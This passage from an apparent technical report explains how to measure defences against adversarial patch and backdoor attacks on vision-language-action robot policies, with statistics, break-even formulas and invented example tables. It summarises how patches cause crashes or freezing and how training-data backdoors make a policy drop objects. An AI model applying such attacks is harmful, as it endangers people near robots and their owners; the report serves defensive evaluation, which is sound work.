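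The main results do not report the certification rate separately, which is needed to work out how many certified rollouts failed. Each such failure is direct evidence against the assumption of dual-mask rollout correctness. If 80 per cent of a policy's rollouts were certified and 76 per cent were both certified and successful, the assumption would have failed in 4 per cent of rollouts.

The results table also omits benign success rates with the defence on. The fine-tuned OpenVLA had a 94 per cent success rate with a patch and the defence, compared with the 76.5 per cent Kim and colleagues reported for the original OpenVLA without either. Some of the improvement probably comes from the extra training, so a fair comparison would include the fine-tuned policy without the mask test.

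At least 94 per cent of OpenVLA-OFT's rollouts passed with a patch in view, which is also surprisingly high. If the calibration episodes all had different scores and resembled the test episodes, close to half of new clean episodes should pass. Perhaps the calibration episodes were harder than the test episodes, or too few to set the tolerance reliably. The proof would still hold, because it works for any tolerance, but the certification rate on new clean episodes would help to explain the high pass rate.

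Each certificate applies only to the rollout in which the queries passed, so certified success is not a lower bound on success under every possible patch. Another patch might cause all the first masks to fail at some query, and the robot would then execute an uncertified action. Lu and colleagues used patches from existing attack methods, so a useful adaptive test would optimise a patch to make the mask test fail. By contrast, the reward bound by Kumar and colleagues covers every attack within the budget in advance, but that budget is too small for patches.

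The proof also holds only if the patch stays within the size limit in every camera view, even when the wrist camera is close to it. A higher limit requires more or larger masks, and both defended and certified success fell as Lu and colleagues raised it.

The mask test runs the policy many times for each query. With 64 masks, one of the arrangements tested, a query takes 66 runs if the first candidate passes and up to 4,161 if none does. At six runs a second, that takes from 11 seconds to more than 11 minutes. The defence stops checking a candidate after its first failed comparison, so the usual time should be well below the maximum. A moving robot would still need a much faster policy or a lot of parallel computing.

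π0.5 completed a pick-and-place task on a physical arm in nine of ten trials without a patch, four of ten with a patch, and six of ten with both a patch and the defence. Three of those six successes were certified. Two extra successes in ten trials could easily be due to chance.

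## How to define and compare failure rates

An evaluator who measures the benign and attacked failure rates on different rollouts can calculate how much more often the policy failed under attack, but cannot tell which failures the attack caused. To identify those failures, the evaluator runs each rollout twice with the same task, starting state and random seed, once with the attack and once without.

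### Matched rollouts

Each of the $n$ pairs then has one of four results:

| | Succeeds under attack | Fails under attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds with no attack** | $a$ | $b$ |
| **Fails with no attack** | $c$ | $d$ |

These counts give four measures:

- The benign failure rate is $(c+d)/n$.
- The attacked failure rate is $(b+d)/n$.
- The difference between the two rates is $(b-c)/n$.
- The attack-induced share is $b/(a+b)$, the fraction of benign successes that turn into failures under attack.

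Although an attack is meant to cause failures, $c$ can be above zero because a patch can also nudge the arm away from a mistake it was about to make. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2026) tested patches made for OpenVLA on a different VLA, π0. On LIBERO-Spatial, π0 failed 4 per cent of rollouts with no patch and none with one of the patches. If the rollouts were matched, every rollout that failed without that patch succeeded with it.

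Without the pairs, the two failure rates give only a range for $b$. In Han and colleagues' study of natural-looking patches, π0-FAST failed 31.0 per cent of LIBERO-Long rollouts with no patch and 46.1 per cent under one of the weaker attacks. If both figures came from the same starting states, the attack-induced failures could be anywhere from 15.1 to 46.1 per cent of all rollouts, and the attack-induced share could be anywhere from 22 to 67 per cent.

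### Policies with random behaviour

A policy that makes random choices can succeed on one run and fail on the next, even from the same starting state. Suppose a policy has a 20 per cent chance of failing from any starting state, and the evaluator runs 100 pairs with no attack in either run. On average, 64 pairs succeed twice, 4 fail twice, 16 fall into $b$ and 16 into $c$. The attack-induced share is then 16/80, or 20 per cent, even though neither run was attacked. The difference between the failure rates is correctly zero, because the chance failures in $b$ and $c$ cancel.

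Fixing the seed removes some of this randomness. With the same seed, a diffusion policy starts each matched query from the same random numbers, so the first action can differ only because of the attack. Once the arm has moved differently, though, the same numbers apply to a different scene. If the gripper was barely going to catch the handle, the attack can cause it to miss, but so could almost any small disturbance, such as a shadow.

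Running each starting state a third time with an unoptimised patch or random noise shows how many results change after a non-adversarial disturbance. A simpler check is to repeat some benign rollouts with the same seed. If their results differ, something other than the seed, such as rounding errors in parallel computation, is varying.

On a physical robot, nobody can reproduce a starting state exactly, but the evaluator can mark the objects' positions to keep starting states similar. The evaluator can also alternate attacked and benign trials so that changes in lighting or wear affect both equally. If the policy is very random, it is better to run each starting state several times in each condition and compare that state's failure rates, because counting attack-induced failures from one pair of trials per state would mix the attack's effect with chance.

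### A worse robot with better scores

The difference and the attack-induced share can both improve when a defence makes the robot worse. Here is an invented test with 100 matched pairs for each policy:

| | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds both times ($a$) | 50 | 45 |
| Fails only under attack ($b$) | 30 | 15 |
| Fails only with no attack ($c$) | 5 | 5 |
| Fails both times ($d$) | 15 | 35 |
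| Attack-induced share | 37.5% | 25% |
| Difference | 25 points | 10 points |
| Attacked failure rate | 45% | 50% |
| Benign failure rate | 20% | 40% |

The defended robot fails more often than the undefended one, both with and without an attack, so its owner should not install the defence. Yet a paper could truthfully report that the defence halves the number of attack-induced failures and reduces the attack's effect from 25 points to 10. The attack has less effect because the defended robot has fewer successes that it can turn into failures. A report on a defence should always give all four failure rates, benign and attacked for each policy, because readers cannot see this problem without them.

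Li and colleagues found an extreme version of this result with a real defence against *backdoor* attacks, in which an attacker tampers with the training data so that a trigger, such as a particular object or word, later sets off a chosen behaviour. The defence, called Safe Prompting, adds a protective sentence to the robot's instructions. It cut the attack's success rate to zero on all four LIBERO suites, but the robot's success rate on ordinary tasks was also zero.

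An undefended policy can look robust for the same reason. In the behaviour-cloning tests described earlier, IBC's failure rate on the Can task hardly changed under attack, because it almost always failed even without an attack.

When a policy often fails without an attack, the attack has less room to raise its failure rate, which can make the policy look more robust than it is. Xu and colleagues tested their patches on two policies that use a wrist camera. On LIBERO-Long, the failure rate rose from 4.9 to 86.4 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT and from 40.8 to 70.7 per cent for π0. That is a rise of 81.5 points for OpenVLA-OFT and 29.9 for π0, but the rise for π0 could not have exceeded 59.2 points. On LIBERO-Spatial, where both policies rarely failed without a patch, the rises were closer, at 38.3 points for OpenVLA-OFT and 26.3 for π0. π0 does seem harder to disrupt, but the LIBERO-Long results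 exaggerate its advantage.

### What papers count as a successful attack

Most papers on attacks against VLAs report either a failure rate or an *attack success rate*. The attack success rate is usually just the failure rate under attack, so it can include failures that would have happened without the attack.

| Paper | Measure | What it counts | Includes benign failures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Failure rate | One minus the task success rate | Yes |
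| Xu and colleagues | Failure rate | One minus the task success rate | Yes |
| Han and colleagues | Attack success rate | Failed rollouts as a share of all rollouts | Yes |
| Wang, Han and colleagues | Attack success rate | One minus the task success rate | Yes |
| Wang, Han and colleagues | Normalised attack success rate | Failures, plus part of a point for each delayed success | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | Untargeted attack success rate | One minus the task success rate | Yes |
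| Li and colleagues | Static attack success rate | Rollouts in which the arm never moves | Only if the arm would have stayed still anyway |
| Li and colleagues | Targeted attack success rate | Rollouts in which the robot performs the attacker's chosen sequence | No, unless it would have done so anyway |
| *When Robots Obey the Patch* | Successful attack on a physical robot | Every failed task | Yes |

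Under Han and colleagues' definition, OpenVLA has an attack success rate of 23.5 per cent with no patch in view and 39.5 per cent when the patch is an ordinary, unoptimised picture. TMA-NES, an attack they tested for comparison that needs the robot's predicted actions but not the model's weights, had a rate of 42.3 per cent. Its optimisation seems to have added only 2.8 points to the ordinary picture's rate, and on LIBERO-Long the ordinary picture caused more failures than TMA-NES.

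Li and colleagues warn that failures counted as attack successes may come from the model's own limitations. In one of their physical tests, they report a 42.5 per cent attack success rate for a printed patch against π0-FAST on a robot arm, but not how often the policy failed without the patch. Versions of the same model with a backdoor failed 40 per cent of ordinary tasks when no trigger was present. If the original policy failed nearly as often without the patch, the patch had little effect.

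Even when a paper gives a benign failure rate, that rate may not come from the same experiment as the failure rate under attack. Wang and colleagues, Han and colleagues and *When Robots Obey the Patch* all report benign failure rates for OpenVLA of 15.3, 11.6, 20.8 and 46.3 per cent on the four LIBERO suites. Independent tests would almost never agree to a tenth of a point on every suite, so the figures probably have a common published source. Xu and colleagues measured 26.9 per cent on LIBERO-Goal in their own test, six points higher than the shared figure of 20.8. An error of that size could hide the entire increase in benign failures caused by most defences described in this report.

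An attacked failure rate is hard to interpret without a benign rate from the same setup, as the patch study by Wang, Han and colleagues shows. When the attacker could use only the first ten frames of a rollout, OpenVLA's failure rates on LIBERO-Long under three earlier attacks were 12.0, 32.3 and 37.3 per cent. The other papers report that OpenVLA fails 46 to 48 per cent of rollouts on that suite with no attack. It is unlikely that all three attacks lowered the failure rate. A better-trained policy or different simulator settings could explain the gap, and a benign test on the same setup would have shown whether the baseline was lower.

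Percentages are also easily confused with percentage points. Xu and colleagues put their defence's performance loss without an attack at 1.6 per cent, meaning that the failure rate rose by about 1.6 percentage points, from roughly 25 to 27 per cent. That is about 6 per cent more failures. The two figures differ more when a policy rarely fails, since a rise from 1 to 2 per cent is one percentage point but doubles the number of failures.

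### How often attacks must happen for a defence to help

Most defences prevent some failures under attack and cause some without one. Whether the owner gains overall depends on how often attacks happen. Let $f$ be the share of rollouts under attack, $B_0$ and $A_0$ the benign and attacked failure rates without the defence, and $B_1$ and $A_1$ the same rates with it. The average failure rates are

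$$(1-f)B_0 + fA_0 \quad\text{and}\quad (1-f)B_1 + fA_1$$

Call the benign cost $C = B_1 - B_0$ and the attacked gain $G = A_0 - A_1$. The defence lowers the average if the failures it prevents, $fG$, outnumber those it causes, $(1-f)C$. When $C$ and $G$ are both positive, this happens if

$$f > \frac{C}{C+G}$$

This threshold is the *break-even attack frequency*. A defence that lowers the failure rate under attack without raising it in benign conditions helps however rare attacks are. The defence in the invented test raises the failure rate by 20 points in benign conditions and by 5 points under attack, so no frequency of attacks would justify it.

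The table applies the formula to results from Zhang, Yang and colleagues on LIBERO-Long. SN-TRV is their method of transferring a defence learned on other tasks. Losses and gains are in percentage points.

| Policy and defence | Patches | Benign cost | Attacked gain | Break-even frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, SN-TRV | Fixed | 0.8 | 69.4 | 1.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, SN-TRV | Re-optimised | 0.8 | 36.6 | 2.1% |
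| π0, direct adversarial training | Fixed | 2.4 | 39.8 | 5.7% |
| π0, SN-TRV | Fixed | 5.2 | 38.6 | 11.9% |
| π0, defence from one other suite | Fixed | 10.0 | 30.8 | 24.5% |

On π0, SN-TRV and direct training prevent almost the same number of failures under attack. But attacks have to be twice as common for SN-TRV to prevent more failures than it causes as they do for direct training, mostly because SN-TRV adds more failures when there is no attack. A developer who compared only the failure rates under attack would miss this, since those differ by just over one percentage point.

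A small increase in the benign failure rate is also hard to measure accurately. The 0.8-point increase for OpenVLA-OFT comes from four extra failures in 500 rollouts. If the true increase were 3 points, the break-even frequency against re-optimised patches would be 7.6 per cent instead of 2.1. The π0 figures all come from fixed patches, so the gains against an adaptive attacker would probably be smaller and the break-even frequencies higher.

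On the physical arm, SN-TRV reduced the failure rate under attack by 25.5 points, but we can't calculate the attack frequency at which the defence breaks even because the defended robot's benign failure rate is missing. That frequency would be about 4 per cent if the defence raised the benign failure rate by one point and 28 per cent if it raised it by ten.

The frequency in the formula is the share of rollouts that are attacked, not of days or attackers. One person who leaves a patch on a robot's table for a week attacks every rollout that week, or about 2 per cent of a year's rollouts. The defence may also change the frequency, because some attackers will give up when their patch stops working, while others will try again with a new one. Few owners can estimate the frequency well, but many could say whether it is likely to be above or below 10 per cent.

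### Average and worst case

Plotted against $f$, the fraction of rollouts under attack, each policy's average failure rate is a straight line from its benign failure rate to its attacked failure rate. The lines for the defended and undefended policies cross at the break-even frequency. A worst-case comparison uses only the failure rates at $f = 1$, under the most harmful attack available.

The attack that causes the most failures may be different for each policy. On LIBERO-Spatial, Xu and colleagues found that OpenVLA failed 100 per cent of rollouts under EDPA, their own encoder attack, and about 99 per cent under each of two earlier patches. After adversarial training, it failed 39.4 per cent under EDPA, 46.6 per cent under the patch that misdirects the gripper's movement and 65.4 per cent under the one that maximises action error. The worst-case failure rate therefore fell by 34.6 points,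 from 100 to 65.4 per cent, while the rate under EDPA alone fell by 60.6 points.

The break-even frequency also depends on the choice of attack. On this suite, the defence raised the failure rate without attacks by 3.8 percentage points, so the break-even frequency is 5.9 per cent if attackers use only EDPA and 9.9 per cent if they always choose the most effective of the three patches against the policy they face. Averaging over the three would be appropriate only if attackers picked their patches at random.

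In a stricter worst case, the attacker chooses the best patch for each starting state. With matched rollouts, the evaluator counts a starting state as a failure if any patch makes the robot fail from it. AutoAttack scores images in much the same way.

With a stochastic policy, this method also counts chance failures as successful attacks. If a policy has a 20 per cent chance of failing each benign run, it would fail at least one of three independent runs from about 49 per cent of starting states. The evaluator should therefore do as many benign runs from each starting state as there are attacks, and score them in the same way.

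Even an accurate worst-case failure rate can be a bad guide to which policy to use. For example, one policy might fail in 5 per cent of benign rollouts and 65 per cent of attacked ones, while another fails in 60 per cent of both. The second has the better worst case, but hardly any owner would prefer it, because the first fails less often on average unless more than about 92 per cent of rollouts are attacked.

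The average view suits an owner who has some idea of how often attacks occur and can tolerate occasional failures, as in a warehouse where a dropped parcel costs a few pounds. The worst-case view makes more sense if one successful attack could injure someone, or if the attacker has a good reason to strike and can choose when. In either case, the comparison should include the strongest attack found and the benign failure rate.

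### How bad a failure is

A pass-or-fail score counts all failures equally, however much damage they do. In the physical tests by Li and colleagues, a patch made the arm lose control and crash into a rubbish bin, while a backdoor trigger made another policy open its gripper halfway through a task and drop the food. Their simulated tests also included FreezeVLA, an attack that makes the arm stay still, which would raise the failure rate by as much as either of the other two. Wang and colleagues saw patches drive the gripper out of the camera's view, and warn that such erratic movements could endanger people nearby.

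One way to include severity is to give failures under attack a higher weight. If each costs $w$ times as much as a benign failure, the defence reduces the average cost when

$$f > \frac{C}{C+wG}$$

If a failure under attack is given 10 times the weight of an ordinary failure, the break-even frequency for SN-TRV on π0 falls from 11.9 to 1.3 per cent. A single weight is crude, because some failures under attack would have happened anyway and many do no damage. It is better to record what happened in each failed rollout, so that readers can apply their own weights.

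Recording what happened is especially important for a defence that stops the robot. A *safe stop* could mean that the arm halts within half a second, keeps hold of any object and touches nothing else. The table shows invented results for a detector that stops the robot when it flags a possible attack, with 100 rollouts per row.

| | Completes the task | Stops safely | Fails unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|
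| No attack, no detector | 95 | 0 | 5 |
| No attack, detector | 85 | 12 | 3 |
| Attack, no detector | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Attack, detector | 10 | 80 | 10 |

If a safe stop counts as a failure, the detector raises the benign failure rate from 5 to 15 per cent and leaves the attacked rate at 90 per cent, even though it prevents 80 of the 90 unsafe failures under attack. If an unsafe failure is more than six times as bad as a safe stop, the detector reduces total harm even without an attack.

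Counting safe stops as successes would be misleading, because a robot that never moved would get a perfect score. An attacker may also want the robot to stop, and on a production line the lost time could be the most expensive result. Whether stopping is safe depends on the task. For example, an arm that freezes while holding a pan over a flame needs someone to step in. The clearest report lists completed tasks, safe stops and unsafe failures separately, with and without an attack.

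Partial progress and delay can reveal effects that the failure rate misses. Wang, Han and colleagues score a delayed success as

$$\frac{T_{\text{attack}} - T_{\text{benign}}}{T_{\max} + 1 - T_{\text{benign}}}$$

where $T_{\text{attack}}$ and $T_{\text{benign}}$ are the steps the robot took with and without the attack, and $T_{\max}$ is the time limit. If the attacked rollout finishes sooner, the score is zero. A robot that normally takes 120 steps and needs 170 under attack, with a limit of 220, scores about 0.5. The attack with a 12.0 per cent failure rate on LIBERO-Long had a combined score of 73.3 per cent for failures and delays. The successful rollouts must have used up about 70 per cent of their spare time on average.

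This score requires matched rollouts because it compares each attacked run with the finishing time of its matching benign run. A failed benign run has no finishing time, so the evaluator has to decide in advance how to score that pair.

A partial-progress score helps show where in a task an attack takes effect, but more progress does not always mean less harm. A robot that lifts a glass, then drops and breaks it, gets further through the task than one that never touches the glass, but it does more harm.

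## How many trials are needed and how to report them

If an evaluator repeats a test from new starting states, the failure rates will change a little even though the robot is the same. With more rollouts, the evaluator can distinguish smaller effects from this chance variation. Most defences have a large effect under attack and a small one when there is no attack, so measuring how much a defence worsens normal performance usually takes far more rollouts than measuring how much it protects.

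### The uncertainty in one failure rate

A 95 per cent confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repeated experiments. For $k$ failures in $n$ independent rollouts, with $\hat p = k/n$ and $z = 1.96$, the *Wilson interval* is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The simpler textbook formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, wrongly gives a zero-width interval when no rollouts fail. The table shows how far the Wilson interval extends on each side of the observed failure rate when half the rollouts fail.

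| Rollouts | Points either way |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26 |
| 20 | 20 |
| 50 | 13 |
| 100 | 10 |
| 500 | 4 |

The physical test of the defence that compares the camera with the joint sensors had 20 trials per condition. With a patch in view, the undefended robot failed 15 times (53 to 89 per cent) and the defended one four times (8 to 42 per cent). These intervals don't overlap, so the defence clearly helped. With neither patch nor defence, the robot failed once (1 to 24 per cent). That interval overlaps the defended robot's, so the trials can't show whether the defended robot under attack still failed more often than an undefended robot with no patch in view.

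A robot that completes 100 rollouts without a failure may still fail sometimes. With a true failure rate of 3 per cent, it would complete all 100 about one time in 20, since $0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$. For 20 successes in 20 trials, *Physical AI* (2026) puts the lower limit on the success rate at 83.2 per cent, so the robot could still be failing one time in six.

Many robotics papers don't give readers enough information to judge this uncertainty. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) surveyed 13 papers on VLAs, which most often ran 10 to 20 rollouts per condition. None of the 13 gave confidence intervals or paired tests. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on robot hands and found 19 that report physical experiments without saying how many trials they ran.

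### Matched starts and McNemar's test

Comparing two policies takes more data than measuring one, because both rates are uncertain. *Physical AI* calculates that telling a 60 per cent success rate from a 70 per cent one takes about 356 independent trials per policy. This assumes a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and 80 per cent *power*, the chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists.

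Running both policies from the same starting states can reduce the number of trials needed. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, tested two shirt-folding policies from five starting positions, five times each. Both policies always succeeded from three of the positions and mostly failed from another. If one policy had by chance started from the easy positions more often, it would have looked much better than the other.

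With matched starts, only the pairs in which one policy fails and the other succeeds carry information about the difference. Let $u$ be the number of starts from which only the undefended robot fails, and $v$ the number from which only the defended one does. If the defence makes no difference, each of these *discordant* pairs is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven:

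$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(u,v)} \binom{u+v}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{u+v}$$

Suppose that, of 100 attacked pairs, only the undefended robot fails in 12, only the defended one fails in 3, and both fail in 28. The failure rates are 40 and 31 per cent, and the test gives $p = 0.035$. With the same two rates from unmatched starts, $p$ would be about 0.18. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) uses the exact test for fewer than 25 discordant pairs and an approximation for 25 or more.

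Abuelsamen recommends 57 matched pairs for detecting a 20-point difference. The figure comes from

$$n = \frac{\left[1.96\sqrt{d} + 0.84\sqrt{d-\delta^2}\right]^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the difference in failure rates and $d$ the share of pairs that are discordant. With $\delta = 0.2$ and $d = 0.3$, the formula does give 57. It assumes a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level and 80 per cent power. Each pair is two rollouts, so the total is 114, compared with 186 for unmatched policies that fail 30 and 50 per cent of the time.

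The number of pairs needed depends heavily on the assumption that 30 per cent of them are discordant, and Abuelsamen notes that the literature does not report this proportion. If it is 20 per cent, 37 pairs are enough, but if it is 50 per cent, the test needs 96 pairs and matching does not reduce the number of trials.

For a policy with random behaviour, 30 per cent may be too low. In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the VLA π0.5 repeatedly from the same simulated starts under identical conditions. Two runs gave different outcomes in 38 to 44 per cent of cases, which would raise the number of pairs needed to between 73 and 84. When they also fixed the policy's random numbers, three repeats from each of 100 starts always agreed. A defended and an undefended robot may agree less often than two runs of the same policy, so a short pilot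 test with both policies is the safest way to estimate $d$.

Matching works only if nothing else changes between the two runs. After a laboratory was rearranged, one of the shirt-folding policies failed all eight trials from starting positions where it had succeeded in 13 of 20. Sheng and colleagues found that even in simulation, the success rate of one unchanged policy varied by 14.5 percentage points over eleven batches of runs, more than chance alone would explain. An evaluator who tests the undefended robot one week and the defended one the next could mistake such a shift for an effect of the defence.

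### Showing that a benign cost is small

With SN-TRV, the transferred defence described earlier, OpenVLA-OFT's benign failures on LIBERO-Long rose from 34 to 38 in 500 rollouts, an increase of 0.8 percentage points. Treating the two sets of rollouts as independent, the 95 per cent interval for the change runs from −2.4 to 4.0 points. The result is compatible with either a small improvement or a 4-point increase in failures, so it does not show that the defence leaves benign performance unharmed.

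To test whether a defence raises the benign failure rate by an acceptably small amount, the evaluator first chooses a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest increase the owner would accept. The defence passes only if a one-sided 95 per cent upper limit on the increase is below the margin. For the SN-TRV result, the limit is 3.5 percentage points, so the defence would pass with a margin of 5 points but not with one of 2.

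The break-even formula from the previous section can help set the margin. Suppose the owner expects an attack in 5 per cent of rollouts and the defence lowers the failure rate under attack by 36.6 points, as SN-TRV did against re-optimised patches. The defence then prevents more failures than it causes only if it raises the benign failure rate by less than about 1.9 points, so a 5-point margin would be much too large for this owner.

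Ruling out a small increase in failure rate takes many rollouts. If both policies have a true failure rate of 7 per cent, a test needs about 2,000 unmatched rollouts per policy to show with 80 per cent power that the increase is below 2 percentage points. If the rollouts are paired by starting state and the two policies' outcomes differ in 6 per cent of pairs, the test needs about 930 pairs.

*Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) applies this kind of test outside security. It accepts a robot team that communicates less only if the lower bound on its change in success, corrected for the number of candidates, is no worse than −5 points. Sheng and colleagues likewise set a margin of ±5 points in advance, and wrote "no difference detected" when the interval included zero but extended beyond that margin.

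### Stopping a test early

If an evaluator checks for significance after every few trials and stops as soon as $p$ falls below 0.05, the chance of a false positive rises above 5 per cent. With ten equally spaced checks, it is about 19 per cent. A *sequential test* corrects for the repeated checks.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, developed a sequential test that works like a series of bets. The evaluator starts with one unit of money and bets part of it, before each pair of trials, that the defended robot will do better:

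$$X_{n+1} = X_n\left[1 + \xi_n\,(r_{\text{defended}} - r_{\text{undefended}})\right]$$

Here $X_n$ is the money after $n$ pairs, $\xi_n$ the fraction at stake and $r$ each robot's score, 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the defended robot is no better, the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore stop at 20 units and claim an improvement with at most a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. With half the money at stake each time, eight wins without a loss are enough, since $1.5^8 \approx 26$.

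Snyder and colleagues applied several such tests to existing comparisons of robot policies. For five physical tasks with a limit of 50 trials per policy, the best test for pass-or-fail scores needed 376 trials in total instead of 500. Scoring partial progress reduced the total to between 260 and 286. The evaluator should decide in advance whether partial progress or task failure is the main result.

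The guarantee assumes that trials are independent and come from the same distribution. Running all the easy tasks first would break this assumption, so tasks should be run in random order. An ordinary Wilson interval is not valid after an early stop. Abuelsamen recommends reporting a *confidence sequence* instead, an interval that stays valid however often someone checks the data.

When testing a defence, the comparison under attack will often finish early because the difference is large. The evaluator can then use the saved rollouts for the benign comparison.

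### Bayesian comparison

A $p$-value is not the probability that a defence works. Bayesian analysis gives such a probability, provided the evaluator states what seemed plausible before the test. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two pancake-flipping policies that succeeded in 15 of 18 and 11 of 17 trials. They began by treating every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, the plausible rates then follow a Beta distribution:

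$$\text{rate} \sim \text{Beta}(s+1,\; f+1)$$

To compare the policies, a computer draws many pairs of rates, one from Beta(16, 4) and one from Beta(12, 7), and counts how often the second is higher. This happens in about 11 per cent of pairs, which is the chance that the policy with the worse score is actually better. With ten times as many trials and the same percentages, the chance would be close to zero.

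The same method makes the SN-TRV result more useful. If we treat all failure rates as equally likely beforehand and the rollouts as independent, there is about a 69 per cent chance that the defence raises benign failures at all, and a 23 per cent chance that it raises them by more than 2 percentage points. An owner can weigh the 23 per cent chance directly against the expected benefit.

### Tasks, training runs and attack seeds

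The calculations so far treat rollouts as independent, but rollouts of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. If $m$ is the number of rollouts per task and $\rho$ the correlation between rollouts of one task, $n$ rollouts are worth only about

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, the usual 50 rollouts on each of a LIBERO suite's ten tasks say as much about new tasks as 85 independent rollouts would.

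For a claim about the ten tested tasks, the evaluator can compute an interval by keeping the tasks fixed and repeatedly resampling the matched pairs within each one. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) does this for 20 tasks with five starts each, and reports the number of discordant pairs in each direction. For a claim about household tasks in general, the evaluator should resample whole tasks. Ten tasks give only a rough interval, so the report should also list the results for each task. Claims about new objects have the same problem. Abuelsamen estimates that testing 20 objects with five trials each leaves an uncertainty of about 20 points either way, and that reducing it to 10 points takes about 93 objects.

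Resampling should also keep repeated runs from the same starting state together. Sheng and colleagues ran three trials from each starting state and resampled the three pairs as a group.

Failure rates can vary between training runs, and testing a single trained network can't measure that variation, however many rollouts are used. Two groups reported failure rates 34 percentage points apart for the same adversarial training method on LIBERO-Goal, as described earlier. Developers should train the defence at least three times with different random seeds, and optimise each attack from several random starts. Three training runs are too few for a reliable interval, so the report should give the result of each run.

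### Choosing the strongest attack without bias

The evaluator should measure the strongest of several attacks again from fresh starts, because its first score is likely to be too high. If ten attacks each have a true failure rate of 50 per cent and the evaluator tests each on 50 rollouts, the highest of the ten scores will average about 61 per cent, purely by luck.

The evaluator should search for an attack separately against the defended and undefended policies, using the same number of candidates and optimisation steps for each. Otherwise the policy that faced the more thorough search will look more vulnerable.

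If the final test covers several attacks or tasks, some differences will look significant by chance. To account for this, *When One Step Is Enough* uses the Holm correction across four tasks. The correction multiplies the smallest $p$-value by four, the next by three and so on, and raises any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match.

### Using simulation to tighten physical estimates

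Simulated rollouts are cheap but can be badly wrong about a physical robot. Abuelsamen cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated trials and 47 of 50 physical trials of the same task. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct for such errors by repeating each physical trial in simulation. In one version of their method, the estimate is

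$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \text{sim}_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\text{real}_i - \text{sim}_i\right)$$

The first term is the failure rate in $N$ additional simulated rollouts, and the second is the simulator's average error on $n$ matched trials. If the simulated failure rate is 20 per cent and the physical robot fails 8 percentage points more often in the matched trials, the estimate is 28 per cent.

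For a diffusion policy, 60 matched trials and 700 extra simulations narrowed the interval from 18.7 to 16.0 points, as much as adding over 25 per cent more physical trials would have. The correlation between simulated and physical scores was 0.72. In a test of π0, where the correlation was near zero, simulation brought no benefit. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulated and real-world results correlate at the level of whole benchmarks. However, the correction needs them to agree on individual starting states or objects.

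A defence test needs matched physical trials in all four conditions. A simulator that predicts benign failures well may still mispredict the effect of a printed patch, because glare, printing errors and camera noise all change how the patch looks.

### From the test plan to physical trials

The steps below describe an invented test of an image encoder trained to resist patches.

1. **Fix the plan.** The evaluator writes down the threat model, the success criterion, a benign margin of 2 points and the rules for excluding a trial. Wording matters here: three of the researchers who worked with Kress-Gazit once watched a robot pour out ice and then knock over the cup, and disagreed about whether it had succeeded.
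2. **Train the defence three times.** Nobody changes the networks after this point.
3. **Run a pilot.** From 100 starts, about 6 per cent of benign pairs are discordant. The evaluator plans 1,500 benign pairs, to leave some room in case the true cost is slightly above zero.
4. **Search for attacks.** Four attack objectives with three random seeds each give 12 candidates for the undefended policy and 12 for each defended network. Each candidate gets 50 rollouts.
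5. **Measure on fresh starts.** The strongest patch for each network goes into the final test, along with the random-patch control.
6. **Move to the physical arm.** The evaluator uses 60 matched starts, aligns the objects with a saved image and runs the conditions in random order within each session. The person scoring the trials can see the patch but doesn't know whether the defence is on.

After the pilot, the simulated part needs about 6,600 rollouts. At 37 seconds each, these take about 68 hours on one graphics card, plus the time to optimise the patches.

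### An example report

The table gives invented results for this test. Brackets contain 95 per cent intervals, which apply to the tested tasks and networks.

| | Simulation | Physical arm |
|---|---|---|
| **Tasks and matched starts** | 10 tasks; 1,500 benign, 300 attacked | 3 tasks; 60 benign, 60 attacked |
| **Threat model** | One fixed patch, up to 5% of the main camera's view; attacker knows the weights and the defence | Same, with a printed patch |
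| **Undefended, benign failures** | 105/1,500 = 7.0% (5.8 to 8.4) | 6/60 = 10.0% (4.7 to 20.1) |
| **Defended, benign failures** | 117/1,500 = 7.8% (6.5 to 9.3) | 7/60 = 11.7% (5.8 to 22.2) |
| **Undefended, attacked failures** | 270/300 = 90.0% (86.1 to 92.9) | 42/60 = 70.0% (57.5 to 80.1) |
| **Defended, attacked failures** | 165/300 = 55.0% (49.3 to 60.5) | 24/60 = 40.0% (28.6 to 52.6) |
| **Benign cost** | 0.8 points (−0.4 to 2.0) | 1.7 points (−7.0 to 10.3) |
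| **Benign pairs: only defended fails / only undefended fails** | 51 / 39 | 4 / 3 |
| **Attacked gain** | 35.0 points (29.1 to 40.9) | 30.0 points (15.9 to 44.1) |
| **Attacked pairs: only undefended fails / only defended fails** | 111 / 6 | 21 / 3 |
| **Three training runs** | Benign 7.2, 7.8, 8.4%; attacked 49, 54, 62% | Second run only |
| **Attack effort** | 12 candidates per network, 50,000 steps each; chosen on separate starts | Chosen patches, re-optimised on images from the arm |
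| **Random-patch control** | Undefended 39/300, defended 30/300 | Undefended 8/60, defended 8/60 |
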